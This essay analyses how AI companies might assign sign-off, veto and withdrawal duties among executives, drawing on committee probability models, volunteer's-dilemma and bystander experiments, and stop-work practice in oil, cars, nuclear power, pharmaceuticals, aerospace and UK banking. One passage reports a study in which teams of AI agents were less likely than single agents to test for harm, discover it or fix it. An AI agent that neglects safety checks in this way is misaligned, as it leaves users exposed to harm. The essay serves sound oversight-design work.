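Suppose three signers review each release independently, and each has a 40% chance of missing the problem in a dangerous model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. If any signer can veto the release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss the problem. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the company stops 93.6% of dangerous releases. A safe model gets through only when nobody raises a false alarm. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the company also stops 27.1% of its safe releases.

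Now suppose at least two of the three signers have to object. The chance that exactly two spot a danger is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three do is 0.216, for a total of 64.8%. The same calculation for false alarms gives 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

| Rule for stopping a release | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One signer decides alone | 60% | 10% |
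| Any one of three can veto | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must object | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Sah and Stiglitz studied rules of this kind in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), for organisations that choose between good and bad projects. They call an organisation a hierarchy if everyone has to approve a project, and a polyarchy if one approval is enough. A release that any signer can veto follows the hierarchy rule, even if the signers have equal rank. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) shows for two people that hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones.

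The better rule depends on how common dangerous releases are and how much harm they do. Compared with requiring two objections, a single veto stops another 28.8% of the dangerous releases and another 24.3% of the safe ones. If one release in 20 is dangerous, the veto is worth having when a dangerous release does more than about 16 times as much harm as a safe one does good. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would easily exceed that threshold, while a chatbot update that might irritate some users probably would not. Sah and Stiglitz likewise conclude that an organisation should require more approvals when the projects it faces are worse.

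This calculation treats a stopped release as lost for good. If a veto only delays the launch for a few days while someone checks, false alarms do much less harm and the argument for a veto gets stronger. But every additional person with a veto adds false alarms. With ten signers instead of three, the company would stop 65% of its safe releases.

If Anthropic's joint approval lets either the chief executive or the RSO refuse a release, the two would stop 84% of dangerous releases and 19% of safe ones under the same assumptions. If the chief executive can overrule the RSO, the figures fall back to 60% and 10%.

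Companies could easily make the mistake of requiring all three signers to agree before withdrawing a model. That rule is strict for a launch, because any one signer can block it, but very lax for a withdrawal, because one reluctant signer can keep a dangerous model running. Under this rule, the same three people would stop 93.6% of dangerous releases beforehand but withdraw only 21.6% of them afterwards.

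### Signers who share information or a boss

The arithmetic holds only if the signers make their mistakes independently. If all three read the same summary and it omits the problem, they will all miss it. If they always reach the same judgment, three signers with a veto stop 60% of dangerous releases, the same share as one signer. In the invented case, all three relied on a list that included the monitor. Unless one of them looked at the running system, the extra signatures gave no protection against a mistake in the list.

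Having the same boss can weaken the veto even more. Suppose each of three signers would object to 60% of dangerous releases, but keeps quiet half the time because the chief executive is impatient to launch. If they keep quiet independently of one another, each objects to 30% of dangerous releases, and the veto stops 65.7% of them. If they all keep quiet on the same occasions, for instance before launches that the chief executive has promised to investors, the veto stops only 46.8%, less than the 60% that one signer who always spoke up would stop.

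Sah and Stiglitz mostly treat each person's error rate as fixed, although they acknowledge that it can depend on how the organisation works. A signer who expects two colleagues to check the release may check it less carefully. They also assume that everyone wants the same outcome and disagrees only about the evidence. A head of product and a safety officer may disagree because the company rewards them for different things, in which case the one who is outvoted has not necessarily made an error.

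A company can make its signers more independent by giving each a different source of evidence. The safety officer could send test requests to the live monitor, and the head of product could check its settings. They should also write down their opinions before seeing each other's, which is a reason for them to review a release at the same time instead of in sequence. Sah and Stiglitz point out that sequential review saves work, because later reviewers never see a project that someone has already rejected, but projects that everyone approves face the longest delays.

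### The volunteer's dilemma

Once a model is running, one person can often get a safeguard repaired, and everyone else benefits without doing anything. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this kind of situation as a game in which each of N people decides whether to act. Anyone who acts loses an amount c, in effort, awkwardness or lost income. If nobody acts, each person loses a larger amount, b. One volunteer is enough, so everyone would prefer somebody else to do it.

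Let q be the probability that each person stays silent. Someone who acts pays c for certain. Someone who stays silent loses b only if the other N−1 people also stay silent, which has a probability of q^(N−1). If one of these choices were better than the other, everyone would make it, so the game settles where they are equally good:

c = b × q^(N−1), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody acts is q^N. If acting costs a fifth of what inaction would cost each person, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

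| People who know of the problem | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |

A person who knows she is the only one who can act always does, because 0.2 is less than 1. Each additional person makes everyone less likely to act, and in this model that outweighs the extra person's help, so the chance that nobody acts rises. In very large groups, it approaches 20%.

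The model assumes that:

- everyone has the same costs and the same losses, and knows this;
- they all decide at the same moment, once, without talking;
- everyone cares only about their own gains and losses;
- nobody has any reason to expect one particular person to act.

Naming a first responder removes the last assumption. If everyone expects the safety officer to act, the others can stay silent, and the safety officer knows that nobody else will step in. He therefore acts, as he would if he were alone. In theory this reduces the chance of inaction from 9% to zero without changing the burden of helping for anyone.

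The person named as first responder needs a backup, because he may be on a flight or embarrassed that he approved the release. If he fails to act more than 9% of the time and nobody takes over, the company does worse than if it had left the matter to all three signers.

The loss in the model is the signer's own, which can be much smaller than society's. An executive may think it very unlikely that anyone will exploit a missing monitor in the next week, and quite certain that withdrawing the AI model will start a row. If he expects to lose more by acting than by doing nothing, he would stay silent even if he were the only person who knew, so dividing the duty differently would not help. The company would have to reduce what he loses by acting or increase what he loses by staying silent.

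### Whether people behave as the theory predicts

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested the game on 648 people in laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each could earn €10 if at least one person in the group volunteered, but volunteering cost either €5 or €8. They played once, without communicating, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100.

Of the groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one. Both rates are slightly higher than the theory predicts, but many of these groups still lost their money. Every larger group had at least one volunteer. The experiment found no steady decline in how often each person volunteered as groups got larger, although the theory predicts one.

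Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game repeatedly in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes this as the usual pattern in such experiments. There is therefore little support for the prediction that adding people makes total inaction more likely, from 4% with two people to 13% with five. However, three signers are a small group, and Kopányi-Peuker's participants failed most often in small groups.

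A task with a worthwhile purpose may reduce the problem further. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter hired more than 2,000 people online to check comments for hate speech. After the paid task, the workers could volunteer to check another 30 comments. If at least one person in a team did so, everyone in the team received €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members. When they told other workers that the extra work had no use beyond the bonus, team size did affect how many volunteered.

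People who join an AI company because they care about safety may behave more like the first set of workers. Even so, if each member of a three-person team volunteers 53% of the time, about one team in ten has no volunteer. Hillenbrand and colleagues also found that workers were more likely to volunteer if they thought others would, which is the opposite of what a purely selfish player would do. A signer may likewise be more likely to take safety reports seriously if he sees his colleagues do so.

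### Bystanders in an emergency

John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment is the best-known evidence on shared responsibility. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, supposedly about college life. The other voices were recordings, and one of them appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were. Those who did help took longer when they thought others were listening.

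As Kopányi-Peuker notes, each session had only one real participant, so the experiment cannot directly show how often a victim would have received help. If real listeners had acted independently, the chance that at least one of them helped would have been 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. This suggests that a company that requires three signatures instead of one would be hardly any safer.

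A 2011 meta-analysis led by Peter Fischer combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. It confirmed that individuals help less when others are present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Later, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were there.

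Psychologists disagree about why individuals hold back. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) argues that this can't explain every case, because some bystanders later report they had not expected anyone else to help. Fear of embarrassment in front of a crowd would also fit many of the results.

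The right remedy depends on why a signer fails to act. A signer who thinks a colleague is handling the problem needs to know that it is his own job. One who is afraid of looking foolish needs permission to be wrong, such as a rule against criticising brief halts that turn out to be unnecessary. Naming a first responder should help with both, since a person told to react to every alarm has little reason to feel embarrassed about a false one.

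### Employees who know the same secret

Employees may say nothing about a problem because everyone knows about it. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) studied this through a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, a laboratory experiment with 163 students, and an imaginary workplace situation given to 440 working adults. According to the business school Maryland Smith's summary of the research (2019), employees were less willing to speak up about a problem when several colleagues also knew of it.

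The effect remained when the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. This suggests that anonymous channels and bans on retaliation, which most of the companies' written policies focus on, will not solve the problem by themselves. Employees also need a reason to think their own report adds something. A company could log known faults where staff can see whether anyone has reported them.

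Hussain and colleagues expected employees to be most likely to stay silent when their peers have good relationships with managers, because those peers could easily raise the problem themselves. Signers are an extreme example, since each knows that the other two can reach anyone in the company. In the invented case, the engineer let all three signers see who else had her message. She could have reduced the risk by writing to the safety officer alone, asking him to reply by a certain time, and telling him that she would go to the chief executive if he didn't.

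Only the survey took place inside a real company, but it shows just a correlation. Employees might, for instance, keep quiet about an open secret because they have already seen managers ignore it. The two experiments deal with that objection, but their participants had no careers at stake.

### Whether a signature makes people more honest

If signing a document made people more careful or honest, a company would have a reason to collect several signatures even when the signers share information. The most famous study of this effect, *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), has been discredited. It reported that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. It used two small laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and data on 13,488 insurance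 policies, for which customers had to report how far they had driven. According to Collins, in *A default of disbelief*, customers who signed at the top reported about 10% more miles, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

All five authors later joined two other researchers to retest the result. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six studies with 5,794 people, including a repeat of the original laboratory experiment with 1,235, and found no effect. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment, which should not happen with random assignment.

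In August 2021, the blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on September 13, according to a note by Mazar (2023), one of its authors. Governments had already spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

The failed replication mainly concerns where people sign, and it is less clear whether signing is better than not signing. One of the original experiments and one of the six new studies included people who signed nothing, and neither found a difference between them and people who signed at the bottom. Kristal and colleagues thought this was too little evidence for a conclusion. Other researchers have found that people who first made an honesty pledge cheated less than people who made none. None of these experiments involved an executive certifying that an AI safeguard works. A company should therefore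 not expect the signature itself to change much, and will get more from requiring each signer to check something specific and write down the result.

Joint decisions can even encourage dishonesty. In a 2015 experiment by Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi, one person rolled a die in private and reported the number, then a partner saw the report and did the same. If the numbers matched, both earned money. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but pairs reported matches about 82% of the time. People cheated less when they worked alone or when one partner had little or nothing to gain.

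If all three signers at an AI company hold shares that will rise after a launch, they resemble the pairs who profited together. That last result suggests paying the safety officer in a way that doesn't depend on the launch, so that at least one signer doesn't share the common interest.

Requiring everyone to agree can also reduce cooperation. Sauermann and Glassmann (2014) let groups decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefited others as well. Groups that decided by majority gave about as much as individuals, while groups that needed unanimity gave significantly less. The experiment was about generosity, not safety, but it is another reason not to require unanimous consent to withdraw a model.

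### How far these results apply to AI executives

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers who risked a few euros and could not talk to each other. Executives at an AI company know each other and can call to find out who is dealing with a problem. They also have formal duties, unlike a student who overhears a stranger's seizure. These differences should make it less likely that all three signers do nothing.

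Commercial pressure makes it less likely that anyone acts. In Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three, success fell from 67% to 41% when the cost of volunteering rose from half the benefit to four-fifths of it. High pay doesn't protect executives from this, because their choice depends on how much they would lose by acting compared with doing nothing, and someone with valuable shares may have more to lose from a delayed launch. A missing monitor also presents no visible danger, unlike a person having a seizure, so it lacks the urgency that seemed to weaken the bystander effect in Fischer's meta-analysis.

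In interviews for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), some product managers who work with generative AI said they had not acted on responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. This was more common at larger and more specialised companies. One said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved the tool he was using. Because the interviewees chose to take part, the interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but they do show that experienced professionals with real influence over a product can think like Darley and Latané's students.

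The experiments are therefore a better guide to what goes wrong than to how often. Signers who don't know whose job it is to respond will probably do so more slowly, and sometimes not at all, but the experiments don't justify telling a board that three signers have a 9% chance of ignoring a report.

### Four ways to divide the duty among three signers

The company in the invented case could have decided in advance who had to respond to the engineer's message. It had at least four options.

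| Arrangement | Who has to act on the missing monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each signer fully responsible | All three | Each may wait for the others |
| Divided areas | Whoever's area includes the monitor | The problem may fall between two areas |
| One lead with deputies | The safety officer, or a deputy if he is away | The lead may be unwilling, not just absent |
| Timed sequence | The safety officer, then the head of product, then the chief executive | People may let their time run out |

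The effect of making each signer fully responsible depends on what counts as a failure. If the company only asks afterwards whether somebody fixed the monitor, each signer can hope that a colleague will do it. Waiting no longer helps him if the company holds him responsible for staying silent, whatever the others did. The company could require every signer to confirm in writing, within a few hours, that he has ordered the repair or knows who has. One of them would still have to coordinate, because three executives may give conflicting orders.

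According to *No One to Blame* (2026), the lack of such a rule leads to the problem of "many hands", in which so many people share responsibility that nobody can say who should answer for a failure.

Dividing responsibility by area works for problems that clearly belong to one person. The EU's Code of Practice does this by making the executive who runs the work responsible for its risks. But the head of product could argue that the monitor is a safety tool, and the safety officer could argue that it is part of the service, so neither takes responsibility. The company could settle this by making whoever first receives a report responsible for the problem until someone else accepts it in writing. If a report goes to several people at once, the company would still need to name one of them in advance.

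Having one lead solves the coordination problem most directly. Anthropic has proposed minimum standards that would require each developer to identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only Microsoft explicitly designated the owners of its risks. It gave Anthropic half marks because the company's policy does not specify whether the Responsible Scaling Officer owns the risks or only advises those who own them.

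An experiment with AI agents gives this option some indirect support. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), teams of agents were less likely than single agents to test for harm, discover it or fix it. Naming one agent as safety lead or adding a group chat made teams behave like single agents, but giving them a safety document did not. The result may not carry over to human executives, but it fits the theory, in which a general reminder to be careful leaves everyone just as unsure about who should act.

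A lead's deputies usually take over when he is away, but they are less likely to when he is present and has chosen to do nothing, because stepping in would mean challenging him. The safety officer in the invented case signed the list that included the monitor, so he may be slow to admit that it was wrong.

In a timed sequence, the duty passes to the next signer when the time runs out, whether the current signer is absent or reluctant. If each of three signers acts 80% of the time when it is his turn, the chance that all three fail to act is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. As with vetoes, this figure assumes that the signers fail independently. If all three are silent because the chief executive wants to keep the model running, the sequence only adds delay.

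When people decide in sequence, the last one has the strongest reason to act because he knows that nobody will act after him. Those before him can work this out and leave it to him. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer and could see if someone came forward. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in around two-thirds of those, the volunteer waited until the last moments.

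A company can counter this by treating a missed deadline as a failure in itself, recording it and reporting it to the board. It should also decide what happens if every signer misses their deadline. The safest default is to take the model offline, or at least stop it from answering questions about biology, until someone takes responsibility for keeping it online. OpenAI similarly requires staff to pause a suspicious training run unless they can rule out the alarm within 30 minutes.

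The best arrangement for the missing monitor would probably combine a named lead with a timed sequence. If the engineer wrote at three o'clock, the safety officer would have until five to restore the monitor or restrict the model. The duty would then pass to the head of product until seven and to the chief executive until nine. After that, the engineer on call would restrict the model without further permission, and a board committee would receive the whole record. Any of the three could order a temporary halt at any time, but resuming would take two of them. The company would sometimes interrupt its service unnecessarily, which is a modest drawback if the halts are short.

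### Proposals written for AI developers

The closest published proposal is in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Under it, every important decision at an AI company should have a named owner senior enough to answer for it. Before the decision, someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome should challenge it in writing. The record would show whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. An independent supervisor would see the full record, and the public would see a summary without the challenger's name.

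Under the proposal, an independent team inside the company would also take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. At the top, someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop certain actions. This addresses a weakness in relying on the three signers, one of whom is the boss of the other two.

Rosenbacke and colleagues do not set the time limits, which would matter a great deal when a safeguard is already off. Their list of actions the outsider could stop covers starting very large training runs, releasing very capable models and letting AI agents work outside a closed environment. It does not clearly cover withdrawing a model that customers already use. The hypothetical engineer would also have to get her concern to the independent team, because the sequence starts there.

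They also acknowledge that people who face too much personal blame will choose whatever decision is easiest to defend, so reviews should judge how someone decided rather than how things turned out. They accept that theory does not establish that their measures would work. They disclose an interest, as three of the four also develop tools for reviewing decisions.

Their most useful suggestion may be that companies should not claim to have a power to halt deployments until someone has used it or tested it in front of independent observers. Companies could test the division of duties in the same way. An outside evaluator could disable a monitor on a copy of the service that no customer uses, have an engineer report the outage to the signers without telling them it is a drill, and time how long one of them takes to respond.

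## Stop authority and personal sign-off in other industries

Oil rigs, car factories, nuclear plants and drug companies have given individuals the power to stop work for decades. Since 2016, British banks have instead made a named executive answer for each main area of the business. All these systems have failed at some point, and public investigators have usually learned far more about the failures than anyone outside an AI company learns about a disputed release.

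### Stop-work authority on oil rigs

Stop-work authority lets any worker stop a task they believe is unsafe. US offshore drilling rules (eCFR) require operators to give everyone on board this authority "without fear of reprisal". It applies to imminent dangers, meaning anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives an order to stop must obey at once. Work can resume when the person in overall charge of the rig decides the danger is over, and the operator must keep a written record of that decision.

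These rules date from 2013, but the Deepwater Horizon rig already had a similar policy when it exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. Its owner, Transocean, required every employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident. In *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, Bromwich (2011) told Congress that the crew had several reasons to stop work that day and that nobody did.

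That evening the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold. Two pressure readings that should have matched did not. The crew attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded, and carried on. The rig exploded about two hours later.

The crew could hardly use their authority to stop work over a danger they hadn't recognised. The official investigation found no evidence that they knew of the many anomalies of the previous two days, according to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon*. BP, which was in charge of the well, had made several decisions that added risk without telling Transocean. The crew could have consulted people who might have recognised the danger. Engineers who visited the rig that day later questioned how the crew had read the test, and BP's onshore officials said they would have insisted on more tests if anyone had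 asked them, according to Claims Journal (2011). A duty to consult someone before accepting a strange result might have done more to prevent the disaster than permission to stop work.

Cost overruns and confusion about authority made matters worse. The well was more than $58 million over budget. After BP reorganised its engineers in early 2010, the well team leader wrote to his supervisor, "What is my authority?", according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*.

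The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, thinks the 2013 rules repeat some of the old policy's weaknesses. CSB (2016) objects to making imminent danger the only trigger. A rig relies on several barriers so that one can fail without causing a disaster, and the agency thinks the loss of a critical barrier should justify a halt even while the others hold. In the invented case of the three signers, the missing monitor is such a barrier. The model still refuses most dangerous requests, so it might be left running under a strict test of imminent danger.

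The US rules make stopping work both a right and a responsibility. Workers may therefore face criticism if they stop and blame if they don't, which could tempt them to avoid looking closely for hazards. British law places no such duty on offshore workers' elected safety representatives, and Norwegian law also frees such representatives from liability for what a halt costs the company.

Another weakness is that management appoints the person who decides when work resumes. In Norway, a safety representative can halt work that poses an immediate danger until the labour inspectorate decides whether it may continue. In Britain and Australia, a dispute can also go to the regulator. The CSB expects that workers and managers would seldom need an inspector, but believes that the possibility of involving one encourages them to settle disputes themselves.

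### Why workers do and don't stop

A promise of no reprisals does little if workers don't believe it. Investigators of a fatal explosion on a Gulf of Mexico platform in 2012 found that fear of losing their jobs had kept contractors from stopping work. Contractors are often the most exposed to danger, and they made up 118 of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon.

A lack of formal authority may not be the main obstacle to stopping work. In 2010 a safety consultancy, the RAD Group, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, two-thirds of them in oil and gas services. These workers said they stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011). A quarter said they held back because the other person would become angry or defensive, and a fifth because stepping in would make no difference. Yet 97% of workers the consultancy surveyed felt they had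 the authority to stop work, according to NASP's *60% of Safety Risks Go Unreported*. The figures depend on people's memories of their own behaviour, and the consultancy offers safety training, so it has an interest in finding a problem.

Direct observation gives better evidence. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months at a water company, where one of the researchers rode along with six repair crews. The crews stopped work often. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better equipment or more people, or because their shift was about to end. They didn't have to justify the decision and didn't think of it as being about safety.

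The company's safety checklists had much less effect. Crews were supposed to cancel a job if they could not meet every item, but the researcher saw this happen only once, when a crew needed a rail observer to work beside a train line. Most of the items that crews could not meet were ones they thought no crew could meet, so handing the job to another crew would not have made it safer.

*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion from ten focus groups in the liquefied gas industry. Whether people stop work depends on their circumstances as well as their willingness. Both studies are small, and repairing a leaking pipe can usually wait a day, unlike a product launch. Still, they suggest that AI companies should give engineers an easier option than a halt. If an engineer could move users to the previous model while a colleague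 repaired the new one, she could treat the switch as routine maintenance and would not have to accuse anyone.

### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly lines are famous for a cord that lets any worker stop production. In practice the cord is first of all a call for help, as Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains:

1. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord, which sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light.
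2. The line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle, which takes perhaps 5 to 30 seconds.
3. A team leader comes to help. If they solve the problem in time, one of them pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
4. If they don't, that segment of the line stops. Small stocks of cars between segments keep the rest of the factory going for up to about ten minutes.

The design depends on someone responding quickly. At one plant described by Lean Blog (2012), Toyota had one team leader for about every eight workers. Stopping at the end of a cycle also keeps workers from having to break off mid-task, which could cause new faults.

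In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, had similar cords but pulled them twice a week. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Ford had created team leaders to answer the calls, but its finance department warned that it might abolish the role if the team leaders didn't prove their worth. It is hard to believe that Ford had only a thousandth as many problems, though two plants are a small sample and not every pull prevents an accident. An AI company whose staff never raise an alarm should likewise consider whether they are afraid to.

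The andon cord lets workers stop the line over faults in assembly, but it does nothing about a bad design or a dishonest executive. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because their accelerators could stick or catch on floor mats. In 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a US criminal investigation into misleading statements it had made about the problem.

### Nuclear reactor operators

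In the United States, only people with a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may operate a reactor's controls, and one of them must be at the controls at all times. An industry standard that the NRC accepts gives these operators the authority and the responsibility to shut down a reactor if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. They must also shut it down if it passes certain limits and the automatic shutdown fails.

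In February 1983, the automatic system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey signalled a shutdown, but the circuit breakers did not open. An operator, who did not need a manager's permission, shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later.

Operators also have written rules for when to shut down, so they don't have to rely on judgment alone. Each reactor's licence lists the equipment that must be working and how long the plant may run without it. If that time runs out, the operators must shut down. At many plants, when no other time limit applies, they must begin preparing within an hour and stop the nuclear reaction within seven hours. An engineer who finds a required pump broken therefore doesn't have to convince anyone that an accident is likely. AI companies could similarly list their required safeguards and how long a system may run without each one.

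The system nearly failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks in reactors of its type and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner resisted, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. The inspection found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay. The operators could have shut the reactor down at any time, but they didn't know about the hole because nothing in the control room showed it.

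### The Qualified Person in European medicine

Every drug manufacturer in the European Union must have at least one Qualified Person, a scientist with the education and experience the law requires. Before a batch of medicine goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify that the company made and tested it according to the law and the terms of the product's approval. The batch stays in the warehouse until the Qualified Person signs, so nobody has to order a halt. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has to step in to stop a release.

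Qualified Persons can rely on tests and audits that other people carry out, but they remain responsible for the certificate. National authorities can discipline or suspend those who neglect their duties, so a Qualified Person can explain a refusal to a commercial manager by pointing out that signing could end their career. However, Qualified Persons are usually employees of the manufacturer. EU medicines law gives them no special protection against dismissal, and a company that dislikes one person's refusals can look for a replacement.

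Qualified Persons refuse batches inside the factory, so outsiders seldom learn how often this happens, but cases where they certified a bad batch are easier to find. From 2012, a Chinese supplier's new process for making valsartan, a blood pressure drug, contaminated it with a probable carcinogen. The standard tests were not designed to detect the substance, so Qualified Persons kept certifying contaminated batches until regulators recalled them in 2018. Someone who certifies an AI model could likewise approve one with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

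### Engineers and managers at Challenger and Boeing

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). They feared cold would stiffen the rubber seals between sections of the rockets. Forecasters expected freezing weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then approved the launch without the engineers' agreement, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

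Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval for the Challenger launch. A manager in Utah signed it instead and faxed it over. NASA's most senior launch officials did not hear before the launch that the engineers had objected. A refusal to sign therefore protects the public only if nobody else can sign instead and senior officials learn of the refusal. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told investigators what had happened, then reversed the demotion when members of Congress objected.

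The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the usual account of the Challenger launch, in which managers overruled engineers for commercial reasons, was too simple. She found that over several years both groups had come to accept damage to the seals as normal, so the engineers had no agreed limit to invoke. They had to defend a new temperature limit in a single evening, with incomplete data. Some said afterwards that NASA had expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Both accounts can be true, because commercial pressure is most effective when the safety rule is unclear.

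The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives selected Boeing employees the authority to check and approve parts of the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf, although Boeing pays them. In a 2016 internal survey that a House committee later published, 39% of respondents had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also examined the 737 MAX's new flight-control software, which played a central part in both 737 MAX crashes. It found that one of these employees had agreed to a plan not to present the software as a new function, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training.

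Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, recommended in 2018 that the company stop the production line because exhausted workers were making more mistakes, but his seniority was not enough to get it stopped. He told Congress that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, the head of the 737 programme replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

In 2020 Congress forbade Boeing's managers to interfere with employees who act for the FAA, and gave the agency more control over who fills those roles. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's new reporting lines had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. An AI company that wants an independent safety officer would need to take decisions about the officer's pay and layoff ranking away from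 the executives whose launches the officer reviews.

### Named executives under the UK Senior Managers Regime

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after a financial crisis in which few executives had faced personal penalties. It later extended the regime to insurers and most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, approve people for the most senior jobs. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what he or she answers for.

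When a firm breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that part of the business if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. Reasonable steps are those one could expect of a person in that position. Managers can delegate work, but they have to choose a suitable person and keep checking. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect, so the regulators have to prove that they did not.

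Firms should normally give each responsibility to one person. If two managers share a responsibility, for example in a job share, the regulators treat each as accountable for all of it.

Penalties can include an unlimited fine and a ban from the industry. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail also commits a criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The offence can also cover a manager who saw the risk and did not try to prevent the decision. Prosecutors do not appear to have used the offence.

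The fine most relevant to the three signers came after TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. A supplier had assured him in writing that the supplier was ready, but he had not done enough to check that its subcontractors were ready too. An AI executive who signs a list of safeguards could make the same mistake by accepting a colleague's word that a monitor works.

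Under a similar regime, the three signers would know before the launch which of them was responsible for the monitor. If it was the safety officer, he would have to show what he did after reading the engineer's message. The chief executive would probably have to explain why he didn't check that the safety officer was dealing with it. Both would find it hard to defend staying silent, even though the regulator would have to prove the case.

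### Whether the British regime works

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group.

In its first five years the regime led to only one completed fine against a senior manager. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. The small number of fines alone doesn't show whether managers behave well or cases are hard to prove.

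The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes how ministers and regulators aim to halve the regime's burden on firms without weakening accountability. Firms could fill some senior jobs by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The government would also remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute and leave them to the regulators' rules. These changes need legislation, but most of the FCA's own first set of changes took effect on April 24, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

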